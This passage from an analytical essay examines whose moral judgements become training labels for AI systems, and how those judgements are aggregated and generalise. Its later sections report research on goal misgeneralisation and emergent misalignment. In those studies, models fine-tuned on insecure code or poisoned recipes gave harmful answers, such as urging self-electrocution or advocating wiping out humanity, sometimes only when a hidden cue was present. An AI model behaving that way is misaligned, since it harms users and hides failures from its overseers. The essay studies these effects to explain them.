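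The public also disagreed with an expert body. Germany's ethics commission on automated driving ruled in 2017 that a car facing an unavoidable accident must not choose between people by personal features such as age, but many of the website's visitors wanted it to. Awad and colleagues argue that regulators need to know which rules the public will resist, because people won't use cars whose ethics they reject. This is a sensible use of the data, and it doesn't require governments to adopt the public's preferences or assume that the majority is right.

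How deeply the public holds these preferences is also uncertain. The Moral Machine made people choose which group would die. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray (2020) also let people choose to treat the lives equally, and most did so when the groups differed in features such as age or sex. In Baum's terms, the two studies differed in measurement, and that difference alone turned an apparent preference for the young into a preference for ignoring age.

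### People who have to live with the decision

People affected by a decision have a strong claim to be heard, because they live with the results and often know things that others miss. Someone on dialysis knows what another year of waiting for a kidney is like. But affected people are rarely impartial. A seventy-year-old and a thirty-year-old who need the same kidney have opposite interests in how much age should count.

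Kidney allocation is the best-studied case of building a wider range of people's views into a medical algorithm. Roughly 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for a transplant, so someone has to set priorities. Most of the research surveys the general public, who are affected mainly because they might one day need a kidney or know someone who does. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg also plan to survey doctors and hospital administrators.

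Some researchers begin by asking participants open questions about which features of a patient should and should not influence who gets a kidney. They then remove duplicates, add features that ethicists have proposed, and check the list with new participants. In early results, almost everyone agreed that urgency, time on the waiting list and the chance of success should count. The vast majority agreed that race, gender, religion and wealth should not. Participants were divided over whether patients' dependents, mental health and criminal records should count.

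The researchers next estimate how much each feature counts. They infer the weights from people's choices, because people are apparently better at naming relevant features than at reporting how much weight they give them. For example, a participant might have to choose between a patient who has waited longer for a kidney and one who has two small children. The participant can give the kidney to either patient or flip a coin. The coin flip lets people indicate that a difference doesn't matter to them, which avoids the Moral Machine's difficulty. The researchers then use machine learning to fit a model of each participant's choices.

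In *Adapting a Kidney Exchange Algorithm to Align with Human Values*, Rachel Freedman, Vincent Conitzer and colleagues asked participants to choose between invented patients who differed in age, drinking and general health. The algorithm used weights derived from these choices only to break ties between sets of exchanges that would achieve the same number of transplants. The public's opinions could therefore change who received a kidney without reducing how many people did. This modest role is appropriate for answers from people who spent a few minutes on the question.

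In a later study by members of the same group, *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024), Kyle Boerstler and colleagues gave participants the same kidney choices in ten sessions over two weeks, changing only the order. In the controversial cases, people changed their answers around 10 to 18 per cent of the time, and more often when they found the choice difficult. A builder who surveys each person once will therefore record some temporary answers as settled views, and even a perfect model of someone whose answers change would sometimes fail to predict what she says the following week.

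Vijay Keswani and colleagues (2025) then interviewed twenty people about their reasons in *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-making?*. Participants used different shortcuts to simplify the choice, some changed their minds, and some had little confidence in their decisions. A simple model that multiplies each feature by a fixed weight captures none of this. Sinnott-Armstrong and Skorburg had foreseen part of the difficulty, noting that having several children may favour a patient, but perhaps not if a court has convicted him of child abuse. A more flexible model could learn that exception from enough examples, but not, from the choices alone, that a participant was unsure or had misunderstood how drinking affects a kidney.

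### Paid annotators

Dataset builders use paid annotators mainly for practical reasons. They can hire hundreds within days, ask several about each case and discard the cases on which the annotators disagree, as ETHICS did. High agreement shows that a label is repeatable, but it is weak evidence that the label is right. Annotators paid by the task also have no reason to spend an hour on a hard case.

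Annotators have an even weaker claim to decide, since nobody elected them and the outcome seldom affects them. Talat and colleagues point out that asking people for their moral opinions can amount to research on human participants, which may call for ethical oversight that ordinary labelling work doesn't receive. Many annotators also work from detailed instructions. If a guideline tells them to mark as wrong any answer that questions a competent patient's refusal, their agreement mostly reflects the guideline, and the person who wrote it has decided the case.

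### The developers

The person who decides which answers are correct often works for the developer. The best argument for letting developers decide is that they are responsible for the system. They know what it can do, can keep thousands of answers consistent, and are accountable to courts and customers when it causes harm. The main objection is that they also profit from it, which gives them a commercial reason to prefer answers that please users or avoid controversy. The public also has not authorised them to settle moral questions for hundreds of millions of people.

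In practice, the leading developers consult several of the other candidates but make the final decision themselves. OpenAI reported in October 2025 that more than 170 clinicians had helped it improve ChatGPT's answers to people in mental distress, some by writing ideal responses and others by rating the model's. This is close to the hospital's method, in which a professional panel provides the correct answers. The clinicians agreed on 71 to 77 per cent of their ratings, so even an expert panel disagreed about a substantial share of the answers.

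OpenAI has also consulted the public. In August 2025 it described a survey that asked more than 1,000 people around the world how a model should behave. It compared their views with its own Model Spec and changed the document in some places where the two differed. The participants' role was advisory, because OpenAI chose the questions and decided which objections to adopt.

Anthropic relies more openly on its own staff. A small group led by the philosopher Amanda Askell wrote most of the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026. The company asked outside specialists in fields such as law, philosophy and theology to comment on a draft, but they had no power to reject it. Claude models then use the constitution to generate much of the training material, including example conversations and rankings of possible answers. A model therefore produces many of the verdicts that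 train its successors, and the human judgement behind those verdicts comes mostly from the constitution.

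## What is lost when a divided panel's view becomes one correct answer?

Choosing a panel doesn't settle the label, because its members may disagree. Suppose ten people judge the case of the drowsy patient (case D), and six would accept her refusal while four would talk to her again first. The builders can give the program either the majority's verdict, 1 for "accept", or the proportion who would accept, 0.6.

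Suppose the program outputs p, and training minimises the squared difference between p and the label. The majority label is 1, so training minimises (p − 1)² and pushes p towards 1, just as it would after a unanimous vote. The program therefore learns to be certain about a case on which four people in ten dissented. The proportional label is 0.6, so training minimises (p − 0.6)² and p settles at 0.6. Training on the ten votes separately has the same effect, because the average error, 0.6(1 − p)² + 0.4p², is also smallest at p = 0.6.

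### Acting on a 0.6

A program that picks the more popular option will accept the refusal under either label. The labels lead to different actions only if the program also takes into account something else, such as how bad each mistake would be. Suppose that wrongly accepting the refusal is ten times as bad as wrongly delaying for another talk. If the program treats 0.6 as the probability that accepting is right, accepting has an expected harm of 0.4 × 10 = 4 and another talk has an expected harm of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so it recommends the talk. A program trained on the majority label would assign almost no risk to accepting.

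But 0.6 is a share of votes. Turning it into a probability of being right requires assumptions about how reliable the voters are, like those in Condorcet's jury theorem. The four dissenters may also have voted as they did because the infection is dangerous, in which case the calculation counts the danger twice. Choosing the ten-to-one ratio is also an ethical judgement.

The program could instead accept such refusals six times in ten, at random. That would give the dissenters their share of the decisions, but two patients in the same condition would get different treatment, and no doctor could give them a reason.

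Small panels make both kinds of label unreliable. If a profession splits 60 to 40 and five of its members judge the case, most of the five will side with the profession's minority about 32 per cent of the time. Majority votes can also label similar cases differently. *Dealing with Disagreements* (2021) gives the example of two sentences with similar content, one labelled hate speech and the other harmless.

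On a rating scale, an average can describe a view that nobody holds. *LeWiDi-2025 at NLPerspectives* (Leonardelli, Casola and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a competition on learning from disagreement. Four people rated, from −5 to 5, whether "Have you seen an alien craft?" means the same as "Have you ever seen an alien?" They answered −1, −3, 5 and 4. The average of 1.25 indicates a weak match, but two people were sure the questions matched and two thought they didn't. Recording the share of people who gave each rating keeps this split visible.

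### When a majority contradicts itself

Committees often have to answer several connected questions about a case. Suppose a three-member committee will override a refusal only if the patient lacks the capacity to decide and the treatment serves her interest. All three members accept this rule, but they disagree about the patient:

| Member | Does she lack capacity? | Does treatment serve her interest? | Override her refusal? |
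|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | yes | yes |
| B | yes | no | no |
| C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Although every member is consistent, the majority is inconsistent because it finds that both conditions for overriding hold but votes against overriding. If the builders record the majority's findings as features and its verdict as the label, they teach the program that a refusal should stand even when the patient lacks capacity and needs the treatment, which no member of the committee believes.

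Legal scholars noticed this problem, now known as the discursive dilemma, in courts with several judges. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) traces versions of it back to 1922. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, give a starker example, in which three employees consider giving up a pay rise to buy a safety device. Majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device would work and that the loss is bearable. Yet each employee rejects a different one of these claims, so all three vote against the sacrifice.

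The same fault can arise in a training set without any vote on the conditions, if one person codes the features of a case and a committee supplies the verdict. Chandak and colleagues' physicians often disagreed about which values were at stake in a case, so such mismatches are probably common. If a later case with the same features ended in an override, GenEth would detect the contradiction and prompt an ethicist. A program that minimises average error, as METHAD does, would produce an output somewhere between the two labels without alerting anyone.

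Majority voting isn't the only procedure with this trouble. List and Pettit proved a general result about procedures that meet three requirements:

- The procedure accepts any combination of individually consistent views.
- It gives every member the same influence.
- It treats every question alike, so that the same pattern of votes always produces the same collective answer.

No such procedure can guarantee collective judgements that answer every question, never conflict and include everything that follows from them.

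So the hospital has to give something up. It could vote only on the conditions and derive the verdict from them. The label would then fit the rule all the members hold, but the hospital would override a refusal that two of its three members wanted to respect. The same procedure would impose a sacrifice on the employees that they all opposed. The procedure also requires agreement on which questions come first, but List and Pettit point out that one person's premise can be another's conclusion.

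The hospital could let the chair decide whenever the votes conflict. The labels would then be consistent, but they would reflect the chair's view. Alternatively, the members could keep talking until their views are closer. Majority votes are certain to be consistent if an odd number of members can be lined up so that, on every question, all those who answer yes are on one side of all those who answer no. Discussion sometimes produces such an order, but not always.

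An easier remedy for a training set is to keep the three members' records separate. A's record has both conditions met and an override, while B's and C's each have one condition unmet and no override. All three fit the shared rule, so a program could learn the rule from them. These records don't settle what should happen to this patient, because somebody still has to determine whether she lacks capacity.

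### A vote among models of voters

In *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) proposed that a machine settle each new dilemma by something like an election. They argued that aggregated opinion can stand in for correct ethical principles, since even ethicists don't agree on those. They built their system from 18,254,285 choices made by 1,303,778 visitors to the Moral Machine website.

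First, the system learns a model of each voter. It describes each possible outcome of a crash with a list of 23 numbers, x, such as how many children would die and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. Voter i has a list of weights, βᵢ, one for each number, and the weighted sum βᵢ · x is the voter's score for the outcome. The larger the difference between two outcomes' scores, the more likely the voter is, according to the model, to choose the higher-scoring one. Training finds the weights that make the voter's actual choices most probable.

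Next, the system averages the weights of all N voters:

β̄ = (1/N) · Σ βᵢ

When a car faces a dilemma, it scores the available outcomes with β̄, an average over 1.3 million models, and picks the highest. The average is computed in advance because a car about to crash has no time to run every model. Noothigattu and colleagues meant the system only for dilemmas that no technical solution or legal rule has settled.

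They also proved that the highest-scoring outcome of a single averaged model of this kind is a winner under all the common voting rules, so builders don't have to choose between the rules. But averaging the weights is already a way of combining opinions, and the proof doesn't show that averaging is fair.

In 3,000 test dilemmas, the averaged model usually picked the same outcome as a Borda count of rankings sampled from the individual models. A Borda count is a voting rule that awards points for each place in a ranking. The two methods agreed 98.2 per cent of the time with two options and 95.1 per cent with ten. Little is therefore lost by averaging the individual models, but this agreement doesn't show that the decisions were right, or even that the individual models were accurate. Each voter made about 14 choices, fewer than the 23 weights the system had to estimate. In a simulation with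 invented voters and ten features, the system picked the correct winner 84.3 per cent of the time after 30 choices per voter and 92.4 per cent after 100. Noothigattu and colleagues concede that 14 may be too few, though they expect many of the errors to cancel out across voters.

The method is better suited to a smaller project at 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh charity that has to decide which organisations receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen donors, recipients, volunteers and staff, who knew the work and were affected by the decisions. Many of them answered as many as 100 questions, and Noothigattu and colleagues report that the resulting models predicted roughly 90 per cent of the voters' choices.

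### How averaging treats a minority

Feffer, Heidari and Lipton (2023), in *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?*, examined the averaging step. They imagined a population of two groups, with identical weights within each group, and calculated how often the smaller group gets its way when the two disagree. One might expect a minority of 40 per cent to prevail in 40 per cent of the disputes. Their model gives it less:

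| Minority's share of the population | Disputes it wins if the groups disagree on half of all cases | Disputes it wins if they disagree on five cases in six |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16% | 6% |
| 40% | 37% | 26% |

The minority does worst when it disagrees most with the majority. If the two groups' weights point in nearly opposite directions, the minority's weights mostly cancel part of the majority's and barely change the combined direction, which is all that affects which outcome scores highest.

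These figures depend on a very simple model. Real groups vary internally, which would change the exact numbers, although Feffer and colleagues argue that the problem would remain. Averaging also gives the minority more influence than the majority labels that most datasets use. With two uniform groups, the minority has no influence on the result if the builders take a majority vote on each case, or if they use the median of each weight instead of the mean.

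The minority's position gets worse if people answer strategically. A majority that wants cars to favour passengers slightly can claim to want it strongly, so that the average lands exactly on its true view. Feffer and colleagues show that the majority can do this whatever the minority reports. If both groups keep adjusting their answers until neither can gain by changing them, the majority wins every dispute. When the groups are almost equal in size and almost opposite in their views, the adjustments never settle. Visitors to a website had little reason to do this, but hospital departments would have more if their answers set the priorities for a scarce treatment.

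Picking one person at random and using her weights for everybody removes the incentive to exaggerate and gives each group a chance of prevailing proportional to its size. But it ignores everyone else's weights, and few people would accept a lottery to choose the ethics of every car on the road.

Giving a minority its fair share of the vote wouldn't protect it from the kind of prejudice that Talat and colleagues feared a model like Delphi could reproduce. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (2019) raises the same worry about the Moral Machine. People whom the majority values less need a rule that their lives count equally, and extra votes can't adequately replace that rule.

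### Keeping each person's labels

Instead of combining votes before training, a model can be trained on each annotator's labels. *Dealing with Disagreements* used a network with shared layers for understanding the text and a separate output for each annotator, so it predicts how each of them would label something new. The network matched or beat the baseline models on seven subjective tasks. Its uncertainty estimates also tracked the annotators' disagreement better than traditional estimates did, which could help a system recognise disputed cases.

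Leonardelli and colleagues' competition let teams try two approaches on the same data, predicting either the proportion of annotators who gave each answer or the answers of particular annotators. One way the competition scored the predicted proportions was to add up their differences from the actual ones. A system that predicts 100 to 0 where people split 60 to 40 is off by 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, even though it has the majority right.

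Ignatev, Li and colleagues (2025), in *DeMeVa at LeWiDi-2025*, showed a language model some of a person's earlier labels and had it predict that person's next ones. Pooling the predictions for different people also gave competitive estimates of the share of people who would choose each label. *Opt-ICL at LeWiDi-2025* (2025) describes a system that also used each person's earlier answers, but whose model was first trained on more than 40 datasets rich in disagreement. *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026) groups annotators who tend to agree and trains one model per group. This did better than using majority labels or training a separate model for each annotator, and it needed less computing than the separate models.

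The gains are encouraging, but they come from tasks such as detecting irony and hate speech, in which one person can label many short texts. An ethicist who has judged twenty cases gives a program much less to learn from. Clustering eases this shortage, but the view of a committee member who fits no cluster is lost again. Some teams in the competition added annotators' age, gender or nationality, and one found that nationality and ethnicity helped most. In a hospital, that would mean partly guessing a nurse's view of a case from her ethnicity. Committee members might also speak less freely if they knew the hospital was storing their votes by name.

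The system still has to combine the predicted answers when it acts. *Beyond Majority Voting* describes its own method as deferring that step. But deferring it is useful, because the hospital can change how it combines the votes without asking anyone to judge the cases again.

### Choosing a jury for the case

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) has users choose whose judgments are combined into an answer. Its system models every annotator in a dataset. The user specifies the make-up of a jury, for example twelve people of whom half are women, and the system draws matching annotators, predicts each one's answer and combines the answers. It repeats this with many juries of the same make-up and reports a typical result. It can also find the smallest change to the jury that would reverse the decision.

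One study tested whether modelling people individually better predicts their ratings of how toxic online comments are. A standard model trained on combined labels predicted some groups' ratings worse than others', with an average error of 0.83 for Asian annotators and 1.12 for Black annotators. Modelling people individually reduced these errors to 0.62 and 0.65.

Eighteen moderators of online communities designed juries, and Gordon and colleagues could analyse sixteen of them. The share of non-White members in these juries was 2.9 times that in the original dataset, and the juries changed about 14 per cent of the decisions. The changed decisions mostly concerned divisive comments. Pairs of annotators had disagreed about those comments 46 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the rest. The choice of panel members therefore matters most in cases where a single label hides the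 most disagreement.

A hospital could use this when a Jehovah's Witness refuses a transfusion, by giving Witnesses some of the seats on the jury. It would need enough Witnesses among the people who judged its training cases, and a general panel may include none. The system also only predicts how each of the twelve jurors would judge the case separately, so no juror can hear another's argument and change her mind. Whoever picks the jury can also determine the result. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that a user who selects racist jurors, on purpose or by accident, will get a racist system. They respond that today's datasets also have a jury, which nobody chose openly. That is a good argument for publishing the make-up of the jury, but it doesn't establish who should choose it.

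### Reporting disagreement or declining to answer

Some systems only give advice, and these can tell the doctor that the panel was divided. Current language models seem poor at this unless prompted to do it. In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) collected 1,618 real dilemmas from Reddit, with 51,776 individual judgements of whether the person had behaved acceptably. They asked each model about a dilemma as many times as people had judged it, then compared the model's share of "acceptable" answers with the human share.

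The models matched people well where people agreed. Where people split almost evenly, the share of GPT models' answers favouring a verdict differed from the human share by 0.34 on average, as if the models gave the same verdict 84 times in 100 on a question that divides people 50 to 50. Combining the answers of several different models reduced the gap only to about 0.3. The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Their ten most frequent values, led by autonomy and care, made up 81.6 per cent of all the values they mentioned, compared with 35.2 per cent for people's top ten.

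Russo and colleagues then prompted the models with values sampled from those that people cite on similar topics, and reported a 64.3 per cent improvement in how closely the models matched human judgements. This shows that a model can produce a wider range of answers, but not that training on proportional labels would have the same effect. The range also reflects only the views of one forum's commenters, and a doctor who asks once still gets a single verdict unless the system reports the full range.

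Showing the arguments on both sides may work better than showing a percentage alone. Gordon and colleagues cite an experiment with a simulated AI system in which people who saw arguments for the competing options reviewed more of the contentious cases themselves.

A stricter policy is to answer only when agreement is high. List and Pettit show that a high enough threshold also prevents the discursive dilemma. With three connected questions, such as capacity, interest and overriding, a group never contradicts itself if it endorses only answers that more than two thirds of its members support. In the three-member committee above, no answer meets this threshold, so there is no label to learn from.

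Answering only when a panel broadly agrees leaves people without advice on many of the cases where they want it. Even a program that predicted Chandak and colleagues' physicians perfectly would leave almost half of the dilemmas unanswered if it answered only when more than 70 per cent of them agreed. List and Pettit warn that a group that acts only on broad agreement would usually be unable to get anything done. In a hospital, the lack of an answer can also harm patients, since an infection gets worse while the doctor looks for someone else to ask.

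The Andersons and Hendrycks and colleagues trained their programs only on cases with consensus. This avoids contradictory labels and overruling anyone, but it gives the program no examples of disagreement, and the models trained on ETHICS were weak at recognising it. For a language model, agreed cases may be the least useful to collect, since Russo and colleagues found that models already match people best on those. A program like MedEthEx still needs agreed cases because it starts with no moral knowledge beyond its list of duties.

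## Why can the same correct answers teach different lessons?

Even a panel that judges every case unanimously and correctly can't be sure what a program will learn from its verdicts. Many rules give the same answers on any limited set of cases but different answers outside it, a problem philosophers call underdetermination.

### Counting the rules

METHAD describes a case through twenty questions. If each had a yes-or-no answer, they would distinguish 2^20, or 1,048,576, different cases. A rule, in the broadest sense, is any way of assigning one of two verdicts to every one of these cases. METHAD's 69 labelled cases would fix 69 verdicts and leave 1,048,507 open, so the number of rules that fit all the labels is

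2^1,048,507

This number has more than 315,000 digits. Collecting more labels shrinks it, but that alone doesn't help with new cases. For any unlabelled case, each fitting rule that accepts the patient's refusal has a counterpart that differs only in overriding the refusal in that case. The fitting rules are therefore split exactly in half on every unlabelled case, and this would still be true after half a million labels. A program with no preference among the rules could only repeat the labels it had received and guess at random on everything else.

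Real programs do better because their design favours some rules over others before they receive any labels, which computer scientists call inductive bias. A program that adds up weighted features and compares the total with a threshold can represent fewer than 2^400 of the possible rules on twenty features. MedEthEx had an even stronger bias, because its builders assumed that preventing more harm could only count in an action's favour, and this assumption settled most of the cases outside its training set. A bias like this makes generalisation possible, but it also excludes some rules in advance, and if the correct rule is among them, no number of cases will teach it.

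The choice of features is also a bias, because a program has to treat two cases alike if their features are the same. Yu and colleagues describe the main challenge for machine learning here as finding a representation of dilemmas that works across applications. One proposal they report borrows categories from moral psychology, such as harm, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. These would apply to dilemmas in a hospital as well as in a car, but somebody would still have to decide that they are the right categories.

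More cases help if the rival rules give different answers to them. The hospital's four cases fit the rule "accept the refusal if the patient can fully decide for herself", but they also fit "accept the refusal unless the patient is drowsy or delirious". Ten thousand more cases of the same kind would still fit both rules. A single case of an alert, articulate patient who is convinced that the nurses are poisoning her drip would distinguish between them, but only if someone thinks to include it.

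Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, warns that a program trained on too narrow a set of scenarios can learn unintended morals, "similar to an extremist". He adds that people would rather buy a car that protects its occupants first, and that a manufacturer could hide a bias toward occupants in a neural network, where it might come to light only through long-term crash trends.

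### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) showed the problem with video games in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their experiments are now dated, because the programs were small networks that learned each game from scratch. But the games are simple enough that we can see exactly which rules the training failed to separate.

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, the only source of reward. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When Langosco and colleagues then put it in random places, the trained agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, and the agent had learned to go right. The researchers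 call this goal misgeneralisation, in which a system keeps its abilities in a new setting but uses them for the wrong goal.

The game generates a new layout for each training level, and that variety taught the agent to handle new obstacles but not to prefer coins to the right-hand wall. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2 per cent of the training levels, the agent pursued it far more reliably. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level was enough for the agent to collect coins anywhere.

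A little variation isn't always enough. In another game, a mouse had to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere within a region around that corner, the mouse kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. The number of separating cases a program needs depends on the program as well as the cases, so builders can't calculate it from the dataset alone.

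A third experiment shows the learner's own preference directly. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line, then had it choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Nothing in the training had favoured colour over shape, and only the researchers knew which one they had meant.

### Smiles and smiley faces

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, made a more ambitious version of this argument in *Magical Categories* (2008). He criticised a proposal by the computer scientist Bill Hibbard to train simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Hibbard would then build what they learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that those machines would want people to be happy. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley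 faces.

Hibbard thought this absurd. In *Reply to AIRisk*, he accused Yudkowsky of caring more about dramatic effect than truth, and of confusing reinforcement learning with one particular algorithm. He also argued that a superintelligent machine would recognise expressions better than people do, so it wouldn't mistake a microscopic picture for a happy person.

Yudkowsky answered with a small dataset that has three smiles as positive examples and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negative ones. A machine trained on it later encounters a molecular smiley face. Two rules fit every training example, but only one of them classes the molecule with the smiles. The machine adopts one based on how it generalises, while the correct rule depends on what people value. In this argument, even an intelligent machine that can easily tell the molecule from a human face can put both in the same category.

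Language models give Hibbard's side a better reply than he had in 2008. A model trained on an enormous amount of human writing has already learned to distinguish a happy person from a picture of a smile. Its training examples only have to indicate which of its existing concepts matters, rather than build the concept of happiness out of pixels. In a related comment under Yudkowsky's essay, Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, suggested that forming reliable, deep abstractions may be the key to intelligence. Delphi's results fit this view, since it did well after training on only a thousandth of its data.

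This reply deals with the smiley faces fairly convincingly, but it leaves two difficulties. First, human writing contains many concepts that agree on nearly all ordinary cases. The hospital's labels could indicate what is right, what is legal, what the committee would approve or what avoids a complaint, and a language model has learned all four concepts. Second, Rob Bensinger, another commenter on the essay, pointed to his own argument that a machine may understand human values without caring about them. A model that can explain perfectly what is right may still have learned to give the answers that avoid complaints.

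The other difficulty is that some questions are new to everyone. Yudkowsky imagines training a machine on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece, then asking it whether withdrawing life support from Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage, would be murder. Nobody in ancient Greece was on life support, so the considerations that matter in her case had no influence on the labels. Pretraining is a large improvement because it supplies today's arguments about life support, but it can't supply arguments that people haven't yet had about future technologies.

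### The lesson of the insecure code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that a language model can learn something much broader than its examples (*Nature* published a later version of their paper in January 2026). They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on examples in which a user asks for help with a program and the assistant supplies insecure code without mentioning the flaws. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, mention answers that told users to electrocute themselves, suggested violence as a way to make quick cash and advocated wiping out humanity.

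*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that the training set contained 6,000 examples. The model gave misaligned answers 20 per cent of the time on eight questions that the researchers had selected, and 6 per cent on 48 that they had fixed in advance. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) notes that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open model for programming.

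Betley and colleagues also ran a control experiment in which the user asked for insecure code to teach a class about security. The answers contained nearly the same code, but the broad misalignment largely disappeared, so the code alone can't have caused it. An assistant is careless or malicious if it gives insecure code to an unsuspecting user, but helpful if it writes that code for a teacher who asked for it. The model apparently became more like the kind of assistant that the examples implied.

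*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports this explanation. It describes evidence that language models can infer general properties of the process that produced their training examples. It also cites a result in which fine-tuning a model on one set of facts made it more truthful about unrelated ones. This is encouraging because it suggests that good examples may teach a good character, as bad examples can teach a bad one. But a correct verdict can be consistent with more than one character. For example, "Accept her refusal" could come from a doctor who respects the patient or from one who wants to free up her bed.

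Nadaf tested the explanation inside a model with 14 billion parameters. He compared the model's internal activity on identical answers when its instructions described the speaker as reckless or as careful. Before any harmful fine-tuning, the difference followed a similar pattern across four unrelated subjects. Removing this pattern from the model's activity throughout a harmful fine-tune reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, and adding it to the original model raised them to as much as 45.4 per cent.

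These results suggest that the fine-tuning drew on a distinction the model already had, as one would expect if examples mostly select among existing concepts. However, removing the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow task, so the removal wasn't very selective. And when Nadaf fine-tuned this model on insecure code himself, the teaching version produced at least as many misaligned answers (4.5 to 8.0 per cent) as the original (1.8 to 5.2 per cent), so the contrast that Betley and colleagues found doesn't appear in every model.

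*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) revised the original finding about the control. After fine-tuning on the teaching examples, GPT-4.1 showed significant misalignment when a question contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was for educational purposes. The teaching context had limited the misalignment to certain settings but had not removed it.

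They found the same pattern when they mixed harmful examples with harmless ones. In one experiment, they trained GPT-4o on recipes in which only the fish dishes contained poison. In another, they trained it on a mixture of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations.

| Training data for GPT-4o | Misaligned answers to ordinary questions | Misaligned answers to questions with a cue |
|---|---|---|
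| 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% harmless recipes | 0% | 8.7% when the user is bored on a fishing trip |
| 20% insecure code, 80% helpful conversation | below 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer must fit a code template |
| 90% insecure code, 10% helpful conversation | below 0.4% | 25.0% when the answer must fit a code template |

The same correct answers can fit more than one rule, which is the underdetermination problem again. "Be helpful" and "be helpful unless the conversation involves the sea" lead to the same answers to questions about road trips. A model fine-tuned on an ethics committee's cases might have the opposite problem and apply the committee's standards only when a question reads like a committee case.

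Developers can also change the prompts deliberately to change the lesson. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) describes adding an instruction to the training prompts that asks for the unwanted trait. The model's general behaviour then has to change less to match the examples. Dubiński and colleagues found that this technique, too, can leave misalignment that certain prompts bring back.

Even the length of the answers can matter. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, made a model misaligned by training it on risky financial advice, then trained it on safe advice. About 40 safe examples seemed to realign it, and another round of risky advice didn't make it misaligned again. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. Once the researchers matched the lengths, they could make the model misaligned again. A committee that writes three paragraphs when it overrides a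 refusal and one line when it accepts one could introduce a similar flaw into its training data.

Researchers still disagree about how far emergent misalignment extends. Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour. On a scale from 0 (no change) to 1 (the worst possible result), the average change ranged from 0.001 for one model to 0.565 for another, with no clear relationship to model size. Fine-tuning on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to the usual eight questions in any of the models, although separate tests found more discrimination. They also note that the cause is contested. A rival explanation is that fine-tuning adjusts whatever parts of the network serve the narrow task, and some of those parts happen to affect other behaviour.

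Whatever the mechanism, the examples alone don't determine the outcome. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that a model's internal activity on the test questions before narrow fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards. So a hospital that fine-tuned two different models on the same verdicts could end up with advisers that behave differently.

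### When a feature changes sides

Under the rules discussed so far, each feature always counts in the same direction. Moral particularists, most famously the philosopher Jonathan Dancy, argue that a feature can count in favour of one act and against another, depending on the circumstances. Pleasure usually counts in favour of doing something, but the pleasure a torturer takes in his work makes the torture worse.

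The hospital might face this with patients who are only partly able to decide for themselves. If a family lets a patient make her own choices, their support for her refusal suggests that it is consistent with what they know of her. If the family controls her decisions, their support suggests that the refusal may be their choice rather than hers, while their opposition suggests that it is her own.

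| Case | Does her family control her decisions? | Do they support her refusal? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | no | yes | accept the refusal |
| F | no | no | do not accept it yet |
| G | yes | yes | do not accept it yet |
| H | yes | no | accept the refusal |

No weighted sum of these two features fits all four verdicts. Let c be the starting score, s the weight for the family's support and k the weight for their control, and suppose the program accepts a refusal when the total is above zero. Cases E and H require c + s > 0 and c + k > 0, so 2c + s + k > 0. Cases F and G require c ≤ 0 and c + s + k ≤ 0, so 2c + s + k ≤ 0. These results contradict each other. More examples of the same four kinds would not help, because the program's bias excludes the rule. A neural network with a layer of intermediate nodes can learn it, because a node in that layer can respond to a combination of features.

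People who believe in general principles can reasonably reply that the table describes the cases badly. They can say that the feature that matters in all four is whether the decision is the patient's own, which always counts in favour of accepting it. With that single feature, even the simplest program fits the verdicts. MedEthEx takes this approach with its autonomy score. But somebody still has to judge whether each decision is the patient's own, and that judgement involves the same difficulty the particularist pointed out.

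Marcello Guarini, a philosopher at the University of Windsor, used small neural networks to study the dispute in *Particularism and the Classification and Reclassification of Moral Cases* (2006). Each case described one person killing another or letting another die, and gave a motive, such as self-defence or revenge, or a consequence, such as saving innocent lives. He trained a network to classify cases as acceptable or unacceptable without giving it any moral principles, and it classified many new cases as he would have.

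This supports the particularists' claim that a learner can use earlier cases to judge new ones without anyone stating a principle. But the trained weights may still encode a principle that a person could write down. Guarini also built the new cases from the same kinds of motives and consequences as the old ones, so he had already decided which facts could matter.

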